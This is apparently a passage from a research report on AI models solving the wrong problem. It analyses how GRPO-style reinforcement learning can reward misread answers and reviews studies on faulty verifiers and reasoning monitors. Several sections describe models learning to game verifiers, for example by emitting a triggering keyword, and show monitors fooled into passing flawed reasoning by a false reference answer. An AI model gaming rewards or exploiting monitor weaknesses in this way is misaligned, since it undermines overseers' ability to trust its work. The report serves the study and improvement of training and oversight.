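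If nearly all readers asked to restate the task describe the intended problem, the model misread it. If the readers disagree with one another, the task is ambiguous. If they agree on some other problem, the task's text is wrong.

| Case | What a competent reader could tell | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Physics question about a violin mute | The question concerns the frequency | The model |
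| "Convolution", with the website's definitions | Which meaning applies | The model, if it uses the other |
| "Convolution", without them | Two meanings are possible | The task |
| Erdős-75, from the website's text | Nothing seems to be missing | The task |
| Erdős-728, in its early formal version | Something is missing, but not exactly what | The task, though the solver should say so |

The entry for Erdős-75 depends on how much the solver could look up. Two of the papers that contain the problem state it correctly, so a solver with access to them and a reason to compare them could have found the missing condition. But the flawed version gave no such reason, because it made sense as written and was hard enough to pass for a real open problem.

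Erdős-728 complicates the test in another way, because a reader can infer that a condition is missing but not which one. Erdős and three co-authors published the problem in 1975, and a reader who knows it has been open ever since will not believe that setting a and b equal to n solves it. The missing condition could limit the gap, keep a and b well below n, or do both. A model that finds such a solution is not to blame for the flawed text, but it is at fault if it presents the solution as the answer to a famous open problem without comment. Since many of Aletheia's 50 mismatches led to trivial solutions, checking for suspiciously easy results might have caught a good number of them, though not Erdős-75.

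### Asking, stating an assumption or answering both readings

A solver that notices two readings of a task can answer the more likely one or ask which is intended. Suppose it can solve either, and thinks the more likely reading is intended with probability p. Answering that reading alone gives the right result with probability p. Asking first gives the right result for certain, but the delay and interruption reduce its value by a fraction k. Asking is therefore better when k is less than 1 − p. At p = 0.9, a question is worthwhile only if it reduces the value of the answer by less than a tenth. Asking is nearly always worthwhile before several days of computation on a research problem, but often isn't for a quick homework question.

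Answering both readings makes sense when the extra work is small or nobody is available to reply. Erdős-741, where the answer depends on which kind of "density" is meant, is an example. AlphaProof Nexus disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. Reporting only "solved" or "unsolved" would leave out most of that result.

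Stating the assumption takes one sentence and is worth doing in almost every case, even when the solver is fairly confident. If Aletheia's solutions had opened with the convolution they used, a grader could have compared that line with the website before checking the proof. Feng and colleagues found that checking whether solutions were new and whether they addressed the intended problem was the longest and most arduous part of their study. Stating assumptions does not help when the solver sees no choice to make, as with Erdős-75.

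These mathematical studies give indirect evidence on whether models do any of this. In Sothanaphan's account of Erdős-728, the forum's participants pointed out that the problem was vague, and GPT-5.2 Pro took up the intended version after Barreto asked about it. The grading categories used by Feng and colleagues do not separate solutions that stated a definition from those that silently adopted one. AlphaProof Nexus settled two readings of "density", but people had already written each reading as a separate formal statement, so this is not evidence that it noticed the ambiguity.

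Epoch AI's benchmark cannot supply the missing evidence, because its models work without human contact and succeed only by submitting a proof. Most outcome scores have the same limitation. They give no credit for a clarifying question, while a guess at the intended reading has some chance of being marked correct, so they favour guessing even when a user would much prefer a question. To measure whether models ask or state an assumption when they need to, researchers would have to give them the same problem with and without a needed convention and record how often they did either in each case. Questions about the complete version would count against a model, because asking about every task is little more useful than never asking.

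## What rewarding misread successes does to reinforcement learning

A correct answer that comes from misreading the task inflates a benchmark score but doesn't change the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewarding such an answer can also make the misreading more common, depending on how often attempts that read the task correctly are rewarded too.

### How GRPO credits a misread success

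GRPO, as explained earlier, compares each rollout with the others in its group. Written as a formula, the advantage of rollout i, with reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. A positive advantage makes every token in the rollout more likely and a negative one makes every token less likely, though a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go.

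Suppose a group of eight attempts contains three faithful successes, two misread successes and three failures. An outcome score gives all five successes a reward of 1 and the failures 0, so the mean reward r̄ is 0.625 and the standard deviation σ is 0.48 (dividing by eight). If the misread successes also scored 0, only the three faithful successes would be rewarded.

| Rollouts | Advantage under an outcome score | Advantage if the score rejected misreadings |
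|---|---|---|
| Three faithful successes | +0.77 | +1.29 |
| Two misread successes | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| Three failures | −1.29 | −0.77 |

Accepting the misreadings also affects the other six rollouts. It raises the group average, which lowers the advantage of the faithful successes and increases the penalty for failures. A failed rollout that read the question correctly but made an arithmetic error in the last line would get an advantage of −1.29, while training would reinforce the two rollouts that solved the wrong problem.

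Whether training makes the misreading more common depends on which rollouts failed. If two of the three failures also misread the question, each reading has four rollouts. The faithful ones have an average advantage of +0.26 and the misread ones −0.26, so misreading becomes less common even though two of its rollouts earned the reward. If all three failures were faithful, the six faithful rollouts average −0.26 and the two misread ones +0.77, so misreading becomes more common.

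Successes are reinforced most strongly when they are rare. When a misread success is the only success in its group of eight, its advantage is +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. In the earlier example of a very hard problem with an easy misreading, about 57 per cent of groups of eight would contain no success and provide no training signal. Another third would contain exactly one success, which would be a misreading nine times in ten. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, leaves out the division by σ. The lone success then gets +0.88 and each success in the mixed group gets +0.38, so the gap between them is smaller, but every advantage keeps the same sign.

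When all eight rollouts in a group succeed, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group about which reading was right. If the model answers a question correctly nine times in ten under either reading, this happens in about 43 per cent of its groups.

### When misreading dies out, persists or takes over

The replicator equation from evolutionary game theory describes how a strategy spreads when agents copy whichever strategy has the higher payoff. In the two-strategy form given in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (2024), the share x of agents using the first strategy changes at the rate x(1 − x)g, where g is the difference between the two payoffs. The equation can serve as a simple model of GRPO if the two strategies are the two readings and the payoff is the average advantage.

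As before, m is the share of attempts that misread the question, and a and c are the chances that the verifier rewards a misread and a faithful attempt. The average advantage is (a − r̄)/σ for misread attempts and (c − r̄)/σ for faithful ones. Subtracting one from the other removes r̄, so

dm/dt = κ m(1 − m)(a − c)/σ,

where κ is the speed of learning. The log-odds of misreading, L = log(m/(1 − m)), change at the rate dm/dt divided by m(1 − m), which leaves

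dL/dt = κ(a − c)/σ.

Both κ and σ are positive, so the sign of a − c determines the direction. Misreading dies out when a is below c, persists when they are equal and takes over when a is above c. How common the misreading was at the start affects only the pace, through σ. The table uses the made-up figures from earlier in the report and a question on which the two readings always give the same answer.

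| Case | Starting m | a | c | (a − c)/σ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit answer, matched only by luck | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.9 | −2.29 | Dies out |
| Yes/no question | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.15 | Dies out |
| Both readings give the same answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Persists |
| Very hard problem, easy misreading | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | +0.76 | Takes over |

If the designer wants only faithful answers, c − a is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. *Rate or Fate?* derives the same three regimes for verifiers that flip rewards at random, with learning when J is positive, random drift when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. Tied readings should also drift in practice, because each group is a small random sample. Under the equation from Sinha and colleagues, a tie also favours whichever reading was more common at the start.

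With a KL penalty, the outcome is a stable mixture. For two options, *Rate or Fate?* derives a pull towards the reference model of β(L − L_ref), where β is the penalty's strength and L_ref is the reference model's log-odds. The two forces balance when L = L_ref + κ(a − c)/(βσ). A smaller β moves this balance point further from the reference model.

The weakest assumption is that a and c stay fixed. Training could instead act on each kind of rollout separately, making successes more common and failures rarer within each reading. Faithful and misread successes on the same question have the same advantage, so in this version their ratio stays the same as the failures disappear. After training on one question, the misread share of all answers would equal the misread share of rewarded answers at the start, which is 40 per cent for the group of eight, 5.8 per cent for the yes/no question and about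 90 per cent for the very hard problem. Real training probably falls between this result and the all-or-nothing outcomes in the table, depending on how well the model can learn which misreadings earn reward on which questions.

There is some evidence that equations of this kind describe real training runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on training a language model, uses a replicator-type equation in which a behaviour's log-odds depend on how many within-group standard deviations its rewards lie above those of the alternatives. The Beam team fitted the learning constant to a single run and then predicted how much each component of the reward would rise in 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, which was better than predicting from only the best reward among several samples. The behaviour equation also predicted, from measurements taken before training,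 whether a given reward function would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour. The test did not isolate misreadings, but it supports using a behaviour's starting frequency and its reward advantage to forecast how training will change it.

### What the two-reading model leaves out

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team checked it on several training pipelines and models. The derivation above includes only one such pressure, the gap between two reward rates on one question. The framework covers many tasks at once and predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks.

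That prediction could go either way for misreading. Varied training might strengthen the habit of answering the usual textbook version of a question, because that strategy works across many tasks, unlike confusing two symbols in a question about violins. But careful reading is the most widely useful strategy, and varied training should strengthen it wherever different readings of a question lead to different answers.

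An earlier post from the same line of work, *Physics of RL*, examines what happens when skills change during training. It uses a toy model to study when a language model will come to reason explicitly about its reward. Rollouts with and without such reasoning have separate skill levels, and each skill improves faster when more rollouts use that approach. Skills and habits can also carry over from one task to another. The post describes the toy model's details as unrealistic and offers it mainly as a source of hypotheses.

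In the toy model, misread attempts at the very hard problem start with a large lead over faithful ones. Faithful attempts could overtake them if c rose, but c rises only with practice at the specified problem. At m = 0.3, 70 per cent of attempts provide that practice, and at m = 0.9 only 10 per cent do. An easy misreading can therefore become dominant because of its early lead, even if faithful solving would eventually have received more reward. The toy model probably exaggerates this effect for misreadings, because it assumes that practice at one approach doesn't help the other, but solving a problem with a condition dropped still gives practice at much of the same algebra.

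Around 2021, researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing had corrected the agent for pursuing the wrong goal. This became a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

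### Hints that answer a different question

In the experiment closest to the a − c rule, a model could answer an easier question in place of the real one. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt also included another person's suggestion of one of the four options. The reward depended only on whether the model chose the correct option. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the training condition.

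A model that always picks the suggested option is answering "What did the other person say?", and its chance of reward equals the accuracy of the hints. The researchers could therefore control that chance directly, and did. To measure the habit, they tested each model on 512 questions, with two different wrong hints per question, and checked whether its answers followed the hints. After 100 updates, the models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

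This strategy was right only 50 per cent of the time, so reliable arithmetic would have earned twice the reward. If the small model's arithmetic was right less than half of the time early on, the replicator rule explains the result. Copying a letter takes no practice, so the habit could spread before the arithmetic improved, as in the race described above. A run longer than 100 updates might have reversed the result.

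Soubki and colleagues used the Price equation from evolutionary biology to track hint-following. Under this equation, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each output's probability, plus a second term that is zero when the trait can be determined from the output. If the trait is misreading, and m is the share of misread outputs, the covariance equals m(1 − m) times the difference between the average factors for misread and faithful outputs. This has the same form as the replicator equation, but it holds exactly for any update, whereas the replicator equation assumes that the factors follow the advantages. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured rise in hint-following.

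The hint experiment resembles misreading but is not a clear case of it. The model answered a substitute question that often had the same answer, as the theory requires. But it may have understood the arithmetic question and followed the hint because that was easier. Replacing the hint with a condition that changes the answer on a known share of questions would test misreading itself.

### Flawed reasoning that training leaves in place

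The longer-running evidence concerns flawed reasoning in general. Ding and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judge correct rollouts from three models on a set of competition-style maths problems. A rollout counted as flawed if any step was logically invalid, and by that standard 20 to 40 per cent were flawed. They name guessed answers and skipped reasoning as typical flaws, and they do not count misreadings.

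The higher flawed share on rarely solved problems, mentioned earlier, came from a simulation of training. Rarely solved problems represented an early stage of training, and frequently solved ones represented a late stage. When Ding and colleagues actually trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, the flawed share stayed at about 30 per cent while accuracy rose.

The real run is better evidence about training than the simulation, which only compares hard questions with easy ones at a single moment. The version of the replicator model with separate kinds of rollout predicts the steady 30 per cent, because sound and flawed successes get the same advantage and so keep their proportions. Alternatively, the trained model's reasoning may have improved on familiar questions while it began to solve harder ones, which added new flawed successes.

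In a first trial, Ding and colleagues gave flawed successes the same reward as wrong answers. This penalty slowed the model's improvement early on but led to a clearly higher final score on the 2024 AIME.

The final method, FAPO, uses a milder penalty. Sound successes get a reward of 1, flawed successes 0 and wrong answers −1. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task detects the flaws. If it caught both misread successes in the group of eight, the advantages would be +1.15 for the faithful successes, 0 for the misread ones and −1.15 for the failures. Flawed successes get a negative advantage only once sound successes outnumber wrong answers, which fits the view that they are stepping stones. FAPO lowered the share of flawed successes and raised scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on a set of graduate-level science questions, without making answers longer.

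The penalty has no effect, however, when a misreading is the only success in a group of eight. FAPO gives the misreading a reward of 0 and the other seven rollouts −1. GRPO then rescales the rewards, so the misreading still gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as without the penalty. On very hard problems, where lone misread successes matter most, FAPO would reinforce them at full strength even with a perfect detector. The harsher rule from the first trial would give all eight rollouts the same reward, so the group would have no effect on training.

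The detector is also far from perfect. Ding and colleagues found that many existing models were too critical and flagged minor faults such as unsimplified fractions. Qwen3-32B also supplied the labels for training their own detector, so the 20 to 40 per cent figure partly reflects what that model labelled as a flaw.

### Weak tests that barely changed the outcome

Zhang's programming experiment is the most careful attempt to isolate what false positives do in training. Zhang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark under two reward schemes. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other replaced them with about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. Zhang registered the main comparisons in advance, which prevents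 a researcher from choosing the most striking result afterwards.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but did almost no measurable harm. On new tasks, the model trained with strong tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. Two other model families of similar size also stayed within the margin.

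A false positive here was a program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives that the first model was rewarded for and confirmed that 47.57 per cent were truly wrong (uncertainty range about 36 to 61 per cent). The others mostly reflected faults or oddities in the tests. In the other two families, about 45 and 63 per cent were truly wrong.

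Some of the wrong programs may have come from misreading the one-sentence task descriptions, but the audit recorded whether programs were wrong, not why, so the result applies to misreading only by analogy. The analogy holds in one respect, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, just as an answer key does with the same misreading.

Training did not seem to teach the model to exploit the weak tests. False positives were as common in the first steps as later, and they had not become more common when training reached twice the original number of steps. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different and showed no sign of a shared trick. Zhang concludes that training selected among errors the model already made.

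The a − c rule may explain why the harm was so small. When a task's tests can't distinguish a wrong program from a right one, training favours neither. Most tasks have tests good enough to reject careless programs, so training still favours careful ones on average. The false positives were also concentrated, and according to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of them. In one model family, performance on new tasks with weak tests did improve less after training on the weak tests, but this pattern was not clear in the other two.

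### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Outcomes can be much worse when an error follows a pattern that works on every question. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) planted such errors in an otherwise exact verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers, which let them track each model's true accuracy alongside the reward it received.

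Random errors, in which the verifier flipped a fixed share of its marks, mostly slowed learning without much change in the final accuracy. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid the format. Consistently accepting wrong answers did lasting damage:

| What the faulty verifier accepted | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
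| Wrong answers close to the correct one | Rose, then stalled below normal |
| Any answer containing the word "Certainly" | Stalled at about 64 per cent |
| Any answer containing the word "python" | Collapsed to 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent with an exact verifier |

The two words led to different results because the model learned a style of response along with each. After "Certainly" it usually did the arithmetic correctly. After "python" it wrote something that looked like code and then made up the output, so the reward strengthened a habit that made the arithmetic wrong.

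The initial error rate did not predict the damage well. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer could cause a collapse, while accepting them on both sides let through more wrong answers but led only to a plateau. By about step 50 in the two-sided case, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so almost every rollout earned the reward and the model had little left to learn from.

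The keyword experiments are about gaming the verifier and have little to do with misreading. The near-miss experiment is more relevant, since a model that gives an approximate sum is answering a slightly different question from the one asked. This experiment shows that a coarse score can stop a model from improving at the specified task without destroying what it has already learned.

Unlike a keyword that triggers a verifier error, a misreading earns reward only on questions where both readings give the same answer, which the model can't control. Gupta and Joshi note that models did not exploit a keyword that triggered the error only half of the time, because honest arithmetic earned more reward. The same should hold for a misreading that works on a minority of questions, provided that faithful attempts usually succeed. Occasional checking with an exact verifier helps but may not be enough.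 Using one every ten steps turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using one every two steps, and even then the models kept producing the keyword.

Most other studies in the survey by Gupta and Joshi fit this division between random and learnable errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on a set of maths problems after training with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. In another, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they did this for 10 per cent of questions and by 9.8 points for all of them.

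The replaced answers are closer to misreading than the random flips are, because they resemble an answer key whose author misread the question in the way the model tends to. Training then rewards the shared misreading and rejects faithful answers, so a is high and c is near zero. This combination is the most damaging one in the theory, and a developer could create it by accident by using a language model to write reference answers. But the wrong answers in the experiment had various causes, so the losses can't be attributed to misreading alone.

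### Whether outcome rewards improve the reasoning

Evidence is mixed on whether training on outcomes reliably improves reasoning, which might make misreadings disappear as a side effect. Wen and colleagues found that it increased the number of correct answers with sound reasoning, as described earlier. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measured two other properties of the reasoning trace on 40 puzzle-like tasks, mainly with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

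One property is how much the model's answer depends on its trace, which Yu and colleagues measure by cutting the trace short at different points. The other is whether the trace is complete enough for a second model to work out the answer. The second model sees the trace with the final answer removed, once with the question and once without it, and the trace passes if the second model gives the same answer both times. Dependence fell on 19 tasks, as mentioned earlier, and completeness fell on 17. Both properties reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

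This likely happened because the model didn't need to reason on many of these tasks. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to write out its working. Training on a small number of good traces before reinforcement learning raised both measures, and so did adding the measures to the reward, with no loss of accuracy.

Neither measure would detect a misread success. A trace that carefully solves the wrong problem can completely determine the model's answer. It would also tend to pass the completeness test, because both readings lead to the same answer, so the second model may reach the same conclusion even when it sees the question.

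### How far results from small models carry

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that trained a model. Of these, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. The models in the experiments above range from 0.5 billion parameters, in the hint experiments, to 32 billion, the largest trained with FAPO. Zhang limits the MBPP findings to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and to the training lengths tested.

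Qwen2.5 models can improve even on spurious rewards. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a common set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the problems before. Given the first 60 per cent of a problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Others attribute the gains to the training algorithm or to the strength of the model. Whatever the cause, a Qwen model's rising score on an old benchmark doesn't show that a faulty reward is harmless. This objection applies less to the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, because they used freshly generated sums and found the same pattern in an OLMo model.

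The direction of the rule should carry over to larger models better than the size of any effect. Greater ability affects the rule's inputs in opposing ways. A stronger model misreads less often and succeeds more often when it reads correctly, which both favor faithful reading, but it is also better at finding patterns in what the verifier accepts. The survey describes weak models that avoided exploiting a faulty verifier only because they never produced the output that would have fooled it. Models that learned to list labels instead of stating a rule did so more as training went on.

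A question that a model always solves provides no training signal under GRPO, so developers replace easy questions with harder ones as models improve. This keeps c low on the questions the model learns from, even if the model is far more capable overall. A strong model training at the limit of its ability can then be much like a small model training on moderately hard problems, with few faithful successes and a large reward for any misreading whose answer happens to match the key.

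## Finding misreadings by auditing the reasoning

The reasoning trace may show which problem the model solved when a correct answer doesn't. A reasoning audit checks whether the trace solves the specified problem by valid steps. Most auditors, human or machine, look for a false step. A trace that misreads the task can pass that check, so an audit should first compare the problem the trace solves with the one the task specifies.

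### Comparing the problems

An audit designed to find misreadings has four stages:

1. Restate the task from its text alone. The auditor writes down the quantity asked for, the conditions, the definitions and the scope before seeing the model's solution or the reference answer.
2. Extract from the trace alone the problem that the model actually solved, in the same form. A second person or model should do this without seeing the task.
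3. Compare the two versions item by item.
4. Only then check the steps.

In the violin example, stage 1 produces a question about a frequency and stage 2 produces one about an amplitude, so the mismatch appears before anyone judges the physics. Stage 2 has to rely on the working, because a model can copy a condition correctly at the start of its trace and then never use it. The comparison must also allow for equivalent problems. A model asked how many numbers in a list are not cubes hasn't misread the question if it counts the cubes and subtracts them from the total.

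Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *RCoT*, automated a version of this comparison for school maths. ChatGPT reconstructed the problem from its own solution and split both versions into separate conditions. It then checked whether each condition in one version followed from the other version, and whether both versions asked the same question. The team sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by hand and recorded which errors the method found:

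| Error | Cases | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 6 | 5 |
| Invented or altered a condition | 31 | 16 |
| Misinterpreted the question | 8 | 5 |
| Other, such as calculation or logic | 55 | 0 |

The first three rows are misreadings, and the method found 26 of the 45 misreadings. It found none of the other errors, so it cannot replace checking the steps. Because all 100 answers were wrong, the study doesn't measure how well the method detects correct answers produced by misreading, though the comparison doesn't use the answer.

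The comparison had to be made item by item. In one problem, Rebecca wants to split her eggs into groups of 3, and she also has bananas and marbles. The reconstructed problem put everything into groups of 3. ChatGPT missed this difference when it compared the two texts as a whole, but found it when it compared them item by item. ChatGPT then revised the solutions that failed the comparison. Its accuracy on the GSM8K word problems, initially 79.0 per cent, rose to 82.0 per cent with the item-by-item method but fell to 74.2 per cent with the whole-text method.

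*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reconstruction to decide when a model should decline to answer. If the question reconstructed from the trace differs too much from the original, the model abstains. Across nine datasets, the average accuracy of these decisions was 70 to 76 per cent, depending on the model. But a decision counted as right only if the model withheld a wrong answer or gave a correct one. Abstaining on a correct answer that came from a misreading would therefore have counted as a mistake, so this figure is a poor guide to how well the method finds such answers.

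### Why a search for false steps can miss a misreading

A model can misread the task without writing a false statement in its reasoning. In the yes/no version of the working-days task, the first day doesn't count and the question is whether the total is more than eight. A model could write that there are ten weekdays from 3 to 14 March, that ten is more than eight, and that the answer is yes. All three statements are true, but the model never excluded the first day.

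Yeadon and colleagues' instructions to annotators cover misreadings that involve a false claim about the problem, such as writing 2R for R. They help less when the solver leaves out a condition without saying anything false about it.

Optimisation software can correctly solve the wrong problem. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training language models, describes a planning task in which a company must decide which sites to open. The lowest possible cost is 590. A program that omits the fixed cost of opening a site finds a minimum of 315, and one that omits the sites' capacity limits finds 565. The solver correctly labels all three results "optimal", because each is the best solution to the program it received. Comparing the programs with the specification reveals the missing cost and the missing limits. If the site that served all the demand in the program without capacity limits had been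 large enough to do so, the total would have been correct, and only this comparison would have revealed the omission.

Methods that score the quality of an argument have the same weakness. Kim and Yang's *TRACE* method grades how well claims and evidence fit together. They list sound reasoning about a misunderstood question as one way a wrong answer can get a high score.

Language models that check individual steps also tend to accept steps that look plausible. *C2-Faith* (2026) altered steps in written solutions and examined how the model o4-mini judged them. The altered steps it wrongly accepted were especially likely to contain procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", while the steps it caught were more likely to contain concrete mathematical expressions. This suggests that judges may miss misreadings, because solvers often define the problem in a sentence beginning with "let".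 *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) found that some models sometimes solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution. If such a judge solves the problem correctly and compares final answers, it will pass any solution that reached the right answer through a misreading.

### What monitors do when they know the answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested whether giving a model the correct answer makes it better at finding faulty reasoning. Eight language models acted as monitors for the 237 labelled physics solutions described earlier, marking each solution as flawed or sound and identifying the first faulty step in any they flagged. The team varied the information given to the monitors and measured their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed), where guessing scores 0.5.

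| What the monitor saw | Balanced accuracy | Share of flawed solutions with the first error located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no answer | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| The whole solution, no answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| The solution and an unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| The solution and an answer described as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| The solution, then the correct answer after a first verdict | 0.783 | 0.418 |

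Most of the rise from 0.637 to 0.796 comes from comparing answers rather than from better checking. A program that flagged every solution whose final answer differed from the reference would score 0.888, higher than the monitors' average in any row, without reading any of the reasoning. But it would miss all 24 solutions that had a correct answer but contained an error.

The monitors' results on those 24 solutions matter most for misreadings. Seeing the reference answer raised the share of flawed solutions that the monitors flagged by 30 percentage points when the solution's final answer was wrong, but the share fell from about 52 to 44 per cent when the final answer was right. The uncertainty range for that fall runs from a 20-point drop to a 3-point rise, so seeing the reference answer didn't measurably help, though it may not have hurt either. Among solutions with correct final answers,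 balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Two solutions had no valid argument, and one of them was the violin misreading. For these two, the monitors' average results correspond to 14 flags in 16 judgements without the answer and 9 in 16 with it. Two solutions are far too few for a conclusion, and the monitors may have flagged some fault other than the misreading.

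### The swapped-answer experiment

Yeadon and colleagues tested how much seven of the eight monitors relied on the final answer by keeping the solutions fixed and changing only the answer they told the monitors was correct. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they replaced the true reference answer with the solution's own wrong answer. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to 39 points below the share flagged with no reference answer.

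The false answer even made monitors pass solutions in which they had already found errors. In 177 cases, a monitor that was given no answer had pinpointed the first error. Monitors passed 98 of these solutions when given the matching false answer, but only 2 when given the true answer.

The reverse experiment used 50 sound solutions and supplied a wrong answer as the correct one. Flagging rose by 58 points. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, monitors placed the error in a middle step of the reasoning instead of the conclusion, although the reference labels mark those steps as sound.

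These results show that the monitors used agreement with the reference answer as evidence about the reasoning. That can be sensible if the reference answer is reliable, because a solution that reaches the correct answer is less likely to contain a mistake. But a misread success always reaches the correct answer, so the match always makes its reasoning look sounder. An auditor looking for misread successes should therefore not see the reference answer.

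Without the answer, stronger monitors judged solutions more accurately than weaker ones, but a false answer misled them just as easily. Fable 5, given no answer, flagged 73 per cent of the flawed solutions and passed 96 per cent of the sound ones. On the solutions in the swapped-answer test, showing the matching false answer cut Fable 5's flag rate from 83 to 19 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84 to 27 per cent.

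Monitors located errors best when they gave a verdict before seeing the answer, but seeing it could still change their verdict. Revealing the answer made them withdraw an extra 19 per cent of their flags on correct answers with real errors in the reasoning, compared with simply asking them to reconsider. Keeping the first verdict is therefore safer for finding correct answers that came from misreading the task.

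### How far auditors agree, and what more of them add

People agree much more often that a solution contains an error than on where the error is. In the pilot for the physics study, six annotators independently labelled 18 solutions. Pairs agreed 93 per cent of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 86 per cent on whether there was an error, and only 43 per cent on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised the last figure to 64 per cent. The annotators disagreed most about how to treat lines of thought that the model tried and abandoned. They did not record which problem each solution actually solved, so the study doesn't show whether people would agree more readily on that.

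Models, too, tend to judge answers better than reasoning. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,530 solutions to university-level science and maths questions, choosing ones on which a checking model had given inconsistent verdicts. Experts labelled the answer and the reasoning of each. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking judged the final answer correctly for 89.6 per cent of the solutions, but the solution as a whole for only 78.9 per cent. For GPT-5 with extended thinking, the figures were 90.2 and 88.1 per cent, so the gap nearly closes when the judge reasons more.

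Using several judges can also improve the checking. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), each model independently lists the defects in a solution and cites the step where each occurs. The models then debate the lists under a moderator, or a single judge consolidates them. The moderator sees only the discussion, not the problem or the solution, so that it cannot easily steer the jury towards its own opinion.

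The team tested this on 200 solutions to olympiad-level maths problems in which people had marked the faulty steps. Their measure, balanced F1, is high only when a judge flags the faulty steps but not the sound ones. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after a debate, while the best single copy scored about 69. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 on its own and GPT-5.4 scored 83.9. On a second benchmark, with longer traces from several fields, the three copies' lead over Opus was smaller, at 61.5 to 58.4.

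Most of the gain came from pooling all the jurors' findings, since one juror often found a defect that another had missed. Keeping only the steps that a majority cited did much worse, because jurors who noticed a real fault often cited different steps, as the human annotators also did.

Pooling helps with misses that vary from one reading to the next, but it should do little for a misreading that all the jurors share. For example, an auditor with the habit behind the symmetry-factor mistake could restate that task in the same wrong way. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software security. A program used memory after releasing it, which is a serious bug. The model reported the right type of bug but in the wrong place, because an outdated comment led it to infer that an earlier function released the memory. A second model, acting as judge,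 relied on the same comment and accepted the explanation.

Hu and colleagues address this problem by having the solver fill in a structured record of the variables it tracked, the operations on them and the order of events. An ordinary program then extracts the variables and memory operations from the code and compares them with the record. In the example, the program finds that the model's record left out the real release of the memory and its later use. This is close to the first three stages of the audit, but with a parser instead of a reader, whom the comment might mislead. Hu and colleagues report that their system exposes 87 per cent of the reasoning errors that judges miss in free-form explanations. The method suits code because a program can extract the facts, but the conditions of a loosely worded request are harder to list mechanically.

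*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tests an audit that also withholds the correct answer. The audit mainly checks whether the steps support the conclusion, but one of its four criteria is whether the reasoning is of the causal kind the question calls for. This is meant to catch a model that answers "Do people who take this drug recover more often?" when the question was "Would taking it help them recover?" Such a model has misread which quantity was asked for, and with a yes/no answer the mistake would often go unnoticed. The experiments, on models that are now old, also show how much an audit depends on the auditor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to respond sensibly to criticism when GPT-4o judged it, but GPT-5.2 found that it often gave in to bad criticism.

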